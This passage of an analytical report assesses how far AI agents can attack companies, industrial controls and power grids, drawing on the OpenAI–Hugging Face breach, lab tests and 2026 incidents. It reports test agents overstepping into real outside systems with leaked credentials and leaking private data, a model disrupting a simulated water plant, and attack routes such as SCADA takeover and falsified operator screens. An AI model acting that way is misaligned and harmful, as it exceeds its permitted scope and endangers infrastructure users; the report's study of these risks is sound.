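OpenAI says its agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which may overstate the difficulty. Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gives an attacker more opportunities than a company that only publishes a website does. The agents also started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that much of what the agents did once inside depended on exposed credentials, and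 that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its techniques.

Still, Hugging Face had working monitoring and a capable technical staff, and the agents had to find flaws in its systems on their own. The company was probably a harder target than many ordinary companies but easier than a well-run bank. The breach is relevant to the argument about contest scores because, unlike Zero Energy, it involved a live company with real users and its own security staff.

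#### What harm followed

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for several internal services. They also copied some private data and posted part of it publicly. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents proposed a change to a private program, but nobody adopted it. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

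The agents did little damage relative to the access they had. They controlled so many machines that they could probably have deleted data or shut down services, but doing so would not have helped them with the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A criminal with the same access might have tried to, so the limited damage is poor evidence that a similar attack with a destructive aim would also do little harm.

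OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. This finding is relevant to accidental attacks, but the instructions and software offer little protection against misuse, because an attacker would write different instructions.

#### Other tests that reached outside systems

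During the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents also used accounts on other companies' services and broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal said its own platform was unaffected. In May, agents in OpenAI training runs had twice used Hugging Face credentials that they found in public, once to search for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI found no connection between the second episode and the July breach. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI has also described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the breach. Agents can evidently reach real systems during both training and hacking tests, even when the people running them don't intend it.

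### Success rates in the field

The table compares the deliberate campaigns for which both the number of targets and the number of victims are known, at least roughly.

| Campaign | Organisations attacked | Known to be breached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | about 30 | "a handful" | 17%, if it was five |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | more than 200 | at least 9 | about 4% |
| Storm-0940, with ARTEX | more than 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |

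The shares are rough and may be too low, because some victims may not know they were breached. The Vanguard USA reports that Vapor Panda breached about 140 organisations in 11 days, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's "at least nine" unless the larger figure counts organisations that were attacked rather than breached. The compromise of a shared supplier also raised Storm-0940's figure.

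These rates are far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy, but the results don't conflict. Attackers mostly used cheaper, weaker models with ARTEX and probably spent little effort on each target before moving on, while AISI's agents worked on one network for as long as they needed.

A low success rate hinders an attacker with one particular target more than one who will take anybody's data. A group with a 4% chance of breaching any one organisation has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96^50) of breaching at least one of 50, if the attempts are independent. A group that wants to get into one particular electricity company or bank has only a 4% chance, unless it uses a better model or puts in more effort. In most of the published cases, the attackers stole records, passwords and secrets from whichever organisations they could enter, including banks. None of the reports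 on these campaigns describes an interruption of payments or electricity.

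## Tests of AI on industrial control systems

Most of the attackers in those campaigns wanted data, which they could copy from ordinary computers. To cut off a town's water or electricity, an attacker has to control physical equipment. Several tests since 2025 have measured how close AI agents can get to doing this, using setups that range from contest puzzles to a laboratory with a real robotic arm.

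### How an attack on a machine differs

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs many times a second. At a town's water tank, for example, a PLC might read the water level from a sensor, start the pump that fills the tank when the level falls below two metres, and stop it at four. Operators watch the level on a screen called a human-machine interface. In a larger plant, a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from many controllers and sends them the operators' commands.

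Many controllers carry out any correctly formatted command they receive. Engineers designed the older industrial protocols for networks that only trusted equipment could join, so these protocols don't check who sent a command. An attacker who can reach such a device may not need an exploit. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has used manufacturers' own configuration software to attack controllers at government facilities, water systems and energy sites since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group is linked to Iran.

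Causing a particular physical result is harder. The controller stores the water level as a number in a numbered slot, and the next slot may hold the pump's speed or an alarm threshold. An attacker without the site's engineering documents has to work out which is which. The physical process also takes time. A tank that holds 100 cubic metres, already contains 60 and gains 10 an hour while the pump runs overflows after four hours. Before then, an operator may notice the rising level, or a float switch with no network connection may cut the pump's power. Another town's tank will have different dimensions and perhaps a different switch, so an attack that works at one site can fail at the next.

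Language models learn from text, and far more public text exists about Windows than about any one water plant. The security company Kaspersky expects this shortage of text to become less of a barrier to attackers. According to Help Net Security, it thinks industrial firms are asking public AI models about problems with their operational technology, and that the accumulated information will eventually help attackers. That would depend on developers training new models on those conversations.

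MIT CAMS's *GenAI vs GenAI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity* lists poor visibility among the weaknesses of industrial control systems. Operators who can't see what is happening on their control network may mistake an attack for a fault.

### Puzzles and plans

More than 1,200 teams entered Dragos's 2025 industrial contest, and CAI finished sixth. It solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and missed two, one of which no team solved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that agents can "already identify and exploit OT vulnerabilities faster than human defenders can patch them".

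The contest can't support that conclusion, because it was a Jeopardy-style event in which nobody patched systems. Some of the puzzles involved industrial hardware or recordings of network traffic, but others needed no industrial knowledge. In the example that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe in most detail, worth 400 points, players had to study a program without running it. CAI solved it in under seven minutes by searching the file for readable text that contained the word "flag", which was a sensible way to score points but required no understanding of pumps or circuit breakers.

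Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial sites, tested whether AI models could plan an attack. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the company ran 16,980 tests on ten models, which it did not name. Of these, 13,884 tested a single decision, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. The three leading commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The rate was 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one.

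Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to safeguards. A difference in ability seems more likely, because commercial models usually have stronger safeguards and would be expected to refuse more often. If so, an attacker who avoids commercial models to escape their developers' monitoring also gets a model that is much worse at planning, at least until open-weight models catch up.

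Writing a workable plan is much easier than carrying out an attack. The models planned from information that Frenos supplied, and they sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. On a real network, an agent would discover such a mistake when a command failed, and would then have to find another way. It could also run into obstacles that a written exercise doesn't test, such as locked accounts or outdated network diagrams. Frenos says its study did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

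Some academic work supports the narrower claim about planning. *AttackLLM* (2025) reports that language models generated more and better attack patterns for an industrial control system than human experts did. But its method deliberately avoids the expense of a physical testbed, so it has the same limitation as the Frenos study.

### Simulated plants

In AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower, an agent must carry out a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. As with The Last Ones, AISI gives the agent access to a small network that nobody defends. To reach the industrial equipment, the agent must first get through ordinary office IT, where early models got stuck. AISI reported in April 2026 that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview had also got stuck there.

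An agent that can't get through the office IT stage never reaches the industrial controls, so the early failures showed little about whether models could handle industrial equipment. They were also a poor reason for plant operators to feel safe, because models have more text to learn from about office IT than about any other part of the attack.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate is very uncertain. AISI stresses that the newer version was the same model at a later stage of development, so an estimate of a model's abilities may go out of date before its developer releases a successor.

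GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved Zero Energy, a harder office network where, as Help Net Security notes, nobody responded to the attack. The result doesn't show how well they can attack controllers, but it suggests that the office part of Cooling Tower would no longer be an obstacle for the best models. Models have probably improved partly because they recover better from failed steps. Anthropic reports that in a simulated attack in summer 2025, the much older Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature had failed and switched to another known method.

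A small Stanford course project suggests that an AI agent can disrupt a plant by accident, which is different from being able to control it. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each to look for flaws in a simulated water-treatment plant. The agents had rules of engagement, as professional testers would. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the plant was working and its chemical levels were safe.

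| Model | Flaws found, out of 10 | Checks that the plant passed | Unsafe changes to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Claude Haiku found by far the most flaws, but the simulated plant failed five out of six checks while Haiku was working. The other three models did no damage but found almost nothing. Each model had only one run, so Haiku's result could be a fluke, and Ho warns against treating the scores as a ranking. A real plant might also have safety devices that the simulation lacked. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who only wants to stop a plant may not need to understand the process, although causing a precise physical effect does require that knowledge.

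Researchers have also used AI on simulated plants for defence. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, reports that its tool ALOHA took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water-treatment plant, so that defenders could test themselves against it. This would typically take weeks. PNNL is describing its own tool, but it has less commercial interest in alarming plant operators than a security company does. Its result supports the view that AI saves much time on long industrial attacks, at least when the attack is already known.

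### Booz Allen's tests on real equipment

The most realistic published tests took place in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, released preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the test setup, a model manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Firewalls and separate zones isolated the production equipment from the office network, as in a working factory.

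Booz Allen used two unnamed advanced models from leading developers, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The operators gave the models general directions and the boundaries of the networks, but no source code, engineering documents or advice on operational technology. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

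The models met all eight of the firm's objectives. In one run, a model began acting in the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In another, an agent took minutes to find the robotic arm's programming interface, obtain administrator rights, map the arm's safety zones and limits of movement, and move the arm.

In the SCADA test, a model tried to change what the operators saw, but it edited the wrong version of their interface and their screens stayed the same. It then checked which connections were active, found the version the control room was using, and took over the full display. A plan with that mistake could easily have seemed workable on paper. The same model found that a single SCADA gateway had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands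 to all of them without logging in again.

According to the model's output, an attacker could use this position to manipulate the process and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this. The tests did not show false readings fooling a real operator. A model also worked out how it might impersonate the device that a protective relay was trying to contact. A protective relay trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault, so control over one could be dangerous, but Help Net Security describes the impersonation only as a possible attack route.

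#### Which defences held

Firewalls, separate network zones and protection software slowed the models down, blocked some actions and flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control. The models often found another method or route, so most of these defences delayed the attack but did not end it.

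The blocked motor also affects how to read the main result. Booz Allen counted objectives, and at least one run included a failure along the way, so the score of eight out of eight shows what the models could achieve in this laboratory and is not a 100% success rate.

The approval step makes it harder to tell how the models would have performed alone. They might have done worse, since a person who checks every exploit can stop a bad one before it crashes a controller or sets off an alarm. But they might also have been faster without having to wait for each decision.

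Sixteen minutes is far less than the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, probably because the targets differed. AISI had hardened its network, while in the Booz Allen laboratory the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. According to Help Net Security, the speed was new, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

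#### Independent checks

Booz Allen sells protection against the attacks it tested. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed security assessments of operational technology (OT) and three laboratories of this kind. The firm chose the objectives and built the plant. It didn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests with the same ones. Eurasia Review argues that only independent replication could establish how widely the findings apply.

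Cooling Tower is the closest to an independent check, since AISI has no security services to sell. It confirms that a model can get from an office network to industrial controls, though it did so in three of ten attempts and on simulated equipment. In Ho's project, even a small, cheap model found most of the flaws in a simple simulated plant. Neither tested real machinery, so Booz Allen's account of the robotic arm and the control-room display is still uncorroborated.

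### An intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In May 2026, Dragos reported on its investigation of an intruder who had used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations and look for a way into a utility's controls. The first break-in was in January, according to Smart Water Magazine. When the intruder asked Claude to map an internal network, it picked out a server running vNode, software that connects office systems with industrial ones. Claude had been told nothing about industrial controls, but it identified the server as a gateway to them and rated it an important target.

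According to SecurityWeek, Claude then found that a single password protected the server's login page. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. All the attempts failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control systems.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the AI created no new industrial attack techniques. Dragos was more concerned that the model had identified the target unprompted. Jay Deen, who tracks attackers for the company, wrote that AI had helped "an adversary with no prior objective in OT targeting" to find an industrial system and develop a way to reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns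 Dragos* adds that the attackers seemed to have no experience of targeting OT.

Dragos also sells industrial security, but its account is modest, and the attack it describes failed. The account suggests that AI could increase the risk to utilities even if attack techniques don't improve. Many intruders who want data probably pass by industrial systems without recognising them. If their tools identify these systems and suggest how to get in, more of them will try.

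The case shows much less about what would have happened after a successful login, because guessed passwords failed at the utility and the AI never had to deal with a pump or a valve. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models got in with default passwords. A properly chosen password is one of the cheapest protections a utility can have, and it was apparently enough to keep the AI out in this case.

### What the tests leave out

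The table compares the conditions in each case. "None reported" means that no published account mentions people trying to stop the agent.

| Test or case | Machinery | People trying to stop the agent | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos contest | None | None | Self-contained puzzles |
| Frenos study | None | None reported | Information about the target |
| Cooling Tower | Simulated | None | Access to the network |
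| Ho's water plant | Simulated | None | The target's address |
| Booz Allen tests | Real, in a laboratory | None reported | Network boundaries, and approval of each exploit |
| Mexican utility | Real, but never reached | Not known | The first break-in and the task of mapping the network |

Only Booz Allen's models moved real machinery, and they did so in a controlled way. Moving a robotic arm within its limits is much easier than damaging a production line whose safety devices are working. However, an attack on a factory could be costly even if no machine breaks. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical plant that discovers an intruder in its control system just as a shipment is due to leave. If nobody can trust the temperature and pressure records, the customer may refuse the goods. Such an attack would need only the kind of access that the models obtained in the laboratory.

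The tests also lacked operators who would try to reverse the models' actions, as the staff of a working plant would. Booz Allen's staff were there to approve those actions. Plant operators can switch equipment to local control, as someone had done with the laboratory's motor, or send a colleague to check a gauge when the screens seem wrong. If an agent reaches the controls in 16 minutes, operators have little time to prevent its first command, but they could still limit the damage if the process is slow, as in the water tank example. A fast process, such as a spinning turbine, gives them less time and depends more on automatic protection.

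The evidence on site-specific engineering is more mixed. In the laboratory, the models worked out what unfamiliar equipment did without any documents, which weakens the argument that scarce knowledge protects industrial sites. But a laboratory plant is new and fairly tidy, while a site that has been running for 30 years may have undocumented wiring, replaced parts and settings that only a few employees understand. These would hinder an attacker who wants an exact result, but could make an agent's mistakes more dangerous.

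A more demanding test is technically possible. The SANS Institute built the industrial part of an exercise for NATO's cyber defence centre, using nearly 70 physical devices, including controllers and operators' workstations, and 100 virtual machines. Human teams have to keep a power generation system running while they defend it. An AI agent attacking this system would face people who know the equipment and want to keep it working. No published test of AI on industrial controls has yet included such defenders.

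## What it takes to cause a power cut

An attacker who takes over a power station's controls can probably shut it down, but people outside the plant would rarely notice. Power stations break down regularly, and grid operators keep reserves for that. To leave people without electricity, an attacker has to switch off the substations that supply them, or shut down so much generation at once that the whole grid runs short.

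### How a grid stays up

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether the two match. Its normal value is 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and large generators spin in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators give up some of their rotational energy to cover the difference, and they all slow down together.

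Rotational energy grows with the square of speed. A grid that stores energy E at its normal frequency f0 therefore stores E × (f/f0)² at any other frequency f. Near f0, a small fall in frequency releases energy at a rate of 2E/f0 per hertz. Setting the energy released each second equal to the shortfall in supply, ΔP, gives the speed at which the frequency falls:

df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·E)

Take a 50 Hz grid that stores 150 gigawatt-seconds and suddenly loses 1.8 gigawatts (GW), about the largest single loss that Britain's grid operator plans for. The frequency starts to fall at

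50 × 1.8 ÷ (2 × 150) = 0.3 Hz per second

In Britain, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically when the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, because the grid can collapse completely if it slows much further. Falling from 50 Hz at 0.3 Hz per second, the frequency would reach that level in four seconds, too soon for a person to react, so batteries and partly loaded power stations respond automatically. Suppose 1.8 GW of supply is lost, and they replace it by increasing their output evenly over two seconds. The average shortfall during those two seconds is 0.9 GW, so the frequency drops by 0.3 Hz and stops falling at 49.7 Hz, and no customer loses power.

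Now suppose two losses of 1.8 GW happen at the same moment. The frequency starts to fall at 0.6 Hz per second. After two seconds it is at 49.1 Hz, the reserves are fully in use, and supply is still 1.8 GW short. One second later the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and the relays start to disconnect customers. If total demand is 30 GW, they have to cut off about 6% of it. The same two losses an hour apart might cut off nobody, because the operator could arrange new reserves in between. (The example leaves out smaller effects, such as motors that draw less power as the frequency falls.)

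Britain had a power cut of this kind on 9 August 2019, although nobody had attacked the grid. A wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators dropped out at almost the same time after a lightning strike. Relays then disconnected about 1.1 million customers, who had power again within about 45 minutes.

Protective relays also disconnect a line or a generator before a fault can damage it. This makes lasting damage harder to cause, but one disconnection can lead to others. When a line disconnects, its load moves to other lines, which may disconnect too. In April 2025 a different kind of cascade blacked out most of mainland Spain and Portugal. Excessive voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. Investigators found no cyberattack, and Spain had restored almost all supply by the next morning. Operators can restart even a completely dead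 grid, using power stations that need no outside supply to start, and engineers can work the switches by hand if remote control fails.

### The attacks on Ukraine

Ukraine's grid has suffered the best-documented attacks. Western governments and security companies attribute them to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. The table summarizes what investigators and officials have published about the attacks.

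| Attack | Known time in the network beforehand | Customers cut off | Time to restore supply | What failed for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | At least 6 months | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 hours | Crews closed the circuit breakers by hand |
| December 2016 | Probably several months | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand | Just over 1 hour | A tool for disabling protective relays had a coding error |
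| April 2022 | At least several weeks | None, according to officials, who feared 2 million | – | Defenders found the malware first |
| October 2022 | About 4 months | Not published | Not published | Software for wiping computers reached only the office network |

In 2015 the attackers emailed infected documents to staff at three regional electricity distributors, stole passwords for remote access and spent months learning how the control rooms worked. On 23 December they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, in some cases while operators watched the cursor move on their screens. They also wiped computers, ruined devices that passed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls. Technicians drove to the substations and switched the power back on. The distributors had to run parts of their networks by hand for months afterwards.

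The 2016 attack hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. The malware, Industroyer, could send commands in the grid's own protocols, so the attackers didn't have to click on each breaker. Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted more than a short power cut. If the malware had disabled the protective relays, staff who restored power in a hurry might have damaged the equipment. But the attackers' tool reversed the order of the bytes in the relays' network addresses, so its commands never reached the relays.

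Sandworm's October 2022 attack coincided with Russian missile strikes. The attackers used control software that was already at the substation, and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, thinks they may have needed only two months to develop the industrial part of the attack. If so, Sandworm was getting faster before AI agents could do much of the work.

In the attacks that succeeded in 2015 and 2016, the power came back within hours because the attackers had opened breakers without damaging anything that takes long to replace. An outage of weeks would probably require physical damage to equipment such as large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and which can take more than a year to replace.

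### Water utilities and a British power plant in 2026

In late July 2026 attackers disrupted water utilities across the United States using much simpler methods. They looked for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that were reachable over the internet. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attackers changed the PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords, so the utilities lost the ability to monitor and sometimes control their equipment. At least one utility also found altered control programs. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* that in most cases the devices had no password to begin with.

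According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems with malicious activity in July. Most suffered little. Minnesota listed more than 30 affected systems, but Fortune notes that "affected" meant investigators had confirmed malicious activity, which did not always interrupt the water supply. The worst effects were flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Clayton County, Georgia, whose utility has 300,000 customers, told people to boil their water and restored service within hours.

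*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites a memo from Minnesota's criminal investigators saying that the attackers probably wanted to cause contamination, though nobody had found any when Lyngaas wrote. The damage at each site depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. CISA reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period, which is harder for a utility with few employees.

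Also in July, an attack shut down a small gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on the country's power supply. According to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*, this was reportedly the first time foreign hackers had completely shut down a British generator. A government source in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far too small to be legally required to report cyberattacks.

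The plant's output is not public. If it was 20 MW, losing it would make the frequency in the earlier example fall by only 0.003 Hz per second, and an attacker would have to stop 90 such plants at once to match a loss of 1.8 GW. But Britain increasingly relies on small generators and batteries, as Martin Riley of the security company Bridewell points out in ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*. The government plans to review by 2027 which operators its security rules should cover, according to techUK's *Government sets out ambitions for security and resilience*.

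The attackers may not have controlled the plant throughout its four-day shutdown. The government has not said whether they reached its control systems at all. The operator may have disconnected the plant as a precaution, in which case the attackers would not have needed to know anything about turbines.

#### Who was responsible, and whether they used AI

Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran, which has been at war with the United States since February 2026. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported on 12 August that the US government had not officially named anyone. A week later, CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* said the government had blamed Iran. Either the government's position had changed or CyberScoop was referring to the officials' suspicions.

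Nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks or the British shutdown to AI, as Help Net Security notes. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security, told ITPro that if early reports are correct, the British attackers may have found the plant with AI-generated scripts.

The evidence is better for a separate campaign. On 19 August, US agencies warned that hackers were attacking the popular Siemens S7 series of PLCs with AI-generated scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) lists electricity generation and distribution among the targeted sectors. But *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI) describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

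### Why AI might make blackouts more likely

Sandworm needed people who understood both computer networks and electricity, and few groups have them. An agent could supply part of that knowledge. The Siemens alert says that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that an attacker needs to write working scripts for industrial controllers. Exposed devices may also be easier to find, because automated scanning can cover the whole internet, including controllers that operators used to assume were too obscure for anyone to come across.

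The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of people who work in industrial security gives some support for this. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* reports that 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025. 39% were familiar with automated scanning and exploitation of such devices, and 58% said they had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI.

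These answers are respondents' impressions. Automated scanning is much older than language models, and victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used one. The 58% figure is especially doubtful because so few respondents trust their tools to detect such attacks. The rise in attacks through exposed devices is more believable because respondents did not have to judge whether AI was involved, and the events of July are consistent with it. According to the survey's report, attackers get in largely the same ways as in 2025, but the speed, scale and stealth of attacks have changed.

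In the survey, 26% of organisations that already use AI in their industrial operations let it write data or commands to control systems, and another 26% didn't know whether theirs could. An attacker who compromised an AI system with this access could perhaps push a temperature or pressure beyond safe limits without breaking into a controller.

#### Footholds prepared in advance

Some attackers may not need to break in during a crisis because they already have access. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had been in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology (OT) during a conflict. China denies involvement. The intruders mostly used valid accounts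 and the victims' own administrative tools, so their activity was hard to distinguish from normal work. They spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

Intruders have to maintain their footholds, because a changed password or a replaced server can remove one without their noticing. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, argue that AI could monitor many footholds continuously and replace those that stop working. This is plausible, since agents already do this kind of repetitive work well in network tests. The monitoring and replacement would also create more activity for defenders to notice.

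Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could turn brief outages into lasting ones. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If crews need six hours to restore supply and an attacker can cut it again six hours later, customers are without power half the time even though nothing is broken. As evidence that repeated attacks are possible, they cite two attacks on Iran's petrol stations, which they attribute to Israel. The 2021 attack disabled about 80% of the stations, and the 2023 attack disabled about 70%, after Iran had two years to improve its defences.

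But the two attacks were 26 months apart, and the paper doesn't show that AI was used in either. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that no complete example of such an AI-driven campaign is public. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, where a co-author builds offensive AI agents, so the company benefits if people take such agents seriously.

### Why large blackouts have been rare

The same paper explains well why cyberattacks have achieved so little in war. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of its 2022 invasion, but the effects were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Caracas lost power briefly when US forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, but the cyberattack only supported soldiers on the ground.

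The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whom Bahrami and colleagues cite, explains such results by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. Acting quickly leaves less time to study the target, and a more damaging attack is more likely to go wrong or expose the intruder. The attackers behind Industroyer, for example, could not rehearse on the real substation without revealing themselves, so the error that stopped their most dangerous tool from working went unnoticed until they used it.

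Unfamiliar equipment and automatic safety devices hinder attackers on a grid, as they do at a water plant. If the power still goes out, crews can restore it by hand, as they did in Ukraine. The operator may then switch off remote control, so attackers can't use it to cause another outage. This is a strong argument against the possibility of endless repeated outages, provided that the company has enough trained staff to work without remote control.

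Few groups want to cause a blackout. Criminals earn more from stolen data and ransoms, and an attack on a national grid would attract far more attention from the police and the military. States have reasons to prepare such attacks but also to hold back, since using their access to a grid would expose it and may start or widen a war. This may explain why Volt Typhoon has gone so long without attacking, although the group may also have lacked the ability to do what the agencies fear.

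### Which obstacles AI removes

The table lists what an attacker needs to cause a large power cut. The second column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| What the attacker needs | How much AI probably helps | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed or badly protected equipment | A little, because it was already easy to find | The 2026 water attacks |
| A route from the office network to the controls | A great deal where nobody is watching | AISI's ranges and Booz Allen's tests |
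| An understanding of the equipment | Considerably at simple sites, uncertain at old ones | Booz Allen's tests |
| Enough sites at the same moment | Possibly a great deal | No published test |
| A way to keep the power off | Little, unless crews have too many sites to visit | Ukraine in 2015 |
| Physical damage | Unknown | The failed attempt in 2016 |
| A motive | None, but it may help groups that had only the motive | Suspected Iranian attacks |

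The laboratory tests suggest that AI has reduced the first half of the work more than the second. The scarcity of expertise therefore offers less protection than it did in 2015, at least for sites with poor security. But the attacks of July 2026 required hardly any expertise, so AI would have helped those attackers little. AI matters more in attacks on better-protected companies, where an intruder has to find a way through several networks.

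#### Many sites at once

The ability to attack many sites at once could change the outcome most, because grids can withstand the loss of a single station. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of gaining control of any one power station and needs three of them. If it tries only three, its chance of getting them all is 0.3³, or about 3%. If it tries ten, its chance of getting at least three is about 62%. Agents could work on all ten, while a human team might manage only three.

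This assumes that the attempts are independent, but they probably would not be, because the discovery of one intrusion could lead the authorities to warn every other operator. The attacker also has to keep each foothold until all are ready and then act within seconds, before operators can bring in more reserves. The timing is easy for a computer, but staying hidden at every site is harder, and GPT-6 Astra failed about half of Irregular's evasion tests.

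Attacking more sites also slows recovery. If 20 crews need an hour for each substation, they can restore 30 substations in two hours, but 300 would take them 15 hours. AI can't stop engineers from closing breakers by hand, but it could help an attacker hit more substations than the crews can restore quickly.

#### Attacks through demand and storage

An attacker could also upset the balance between supply and demand by switching many customers' devices on or off together. Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated this in *BlackIoT* (2018) with hijacked appliances such as air conditioners. In their model of Poland's grid, a sudden 1% increase in demand at a busy time started a cascade of failures that cut off 86% of the load. A home battery that switches from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5 changes the balance by 10, so switching 180,000 of them at once would have the same effect as losing 1.8 gigawatts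 of generation.

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) is more reassuring. It modelled a large North American grid and its protective equipment in more detail, and found that an attack on demand could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but was unlikely to cause a complete blackout. This result is probably the better guide to a well-run grid, because automatic disconnection exists to prevent a collapse. The result depends on relays being set correctly and on the grid not already being under strain, as it might be in a heatwave. Neither study used AI. An agent might help someone find a flaw in a popular manufacturer's devices, but the manufacturer's central servers could be a more attractive target than thousands of separate homes.

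#### How large an outage is plausible

A capable state could readily cause a local power cut lasting hours, with or without AI, since Sandworm did it twice by 2016. AI probably makes such an attack cheaper and could bring it within reach of smaller states and some organised groups. An attacker who struck several large sites together could also plausibly cause a short regional outage, but no publicly known cyberattack has caused one.

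There is much less evidence for predictions of a national blackout lasting weeks. To cause one, attackers would have to damage equipment at many sites or keep thwarting crews who had switched to manual control. No AI agent has publicly shown that it can do either.

The shortage of willing attackers helps protect against such an outage, but less so against small ones. The suspected Iranian campaign shows that some groups will disrupt water and electricity when they can, even for little military gain. The attackers targeted small operators whose controllers were exposed to the internet, which Kurt Gaudette of Dragos called "very low-hanging fruit" in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If those operators take their controllers off the internet, the same groups will need more skill to do as much harm, and AI will be more useful to them than it was in July.

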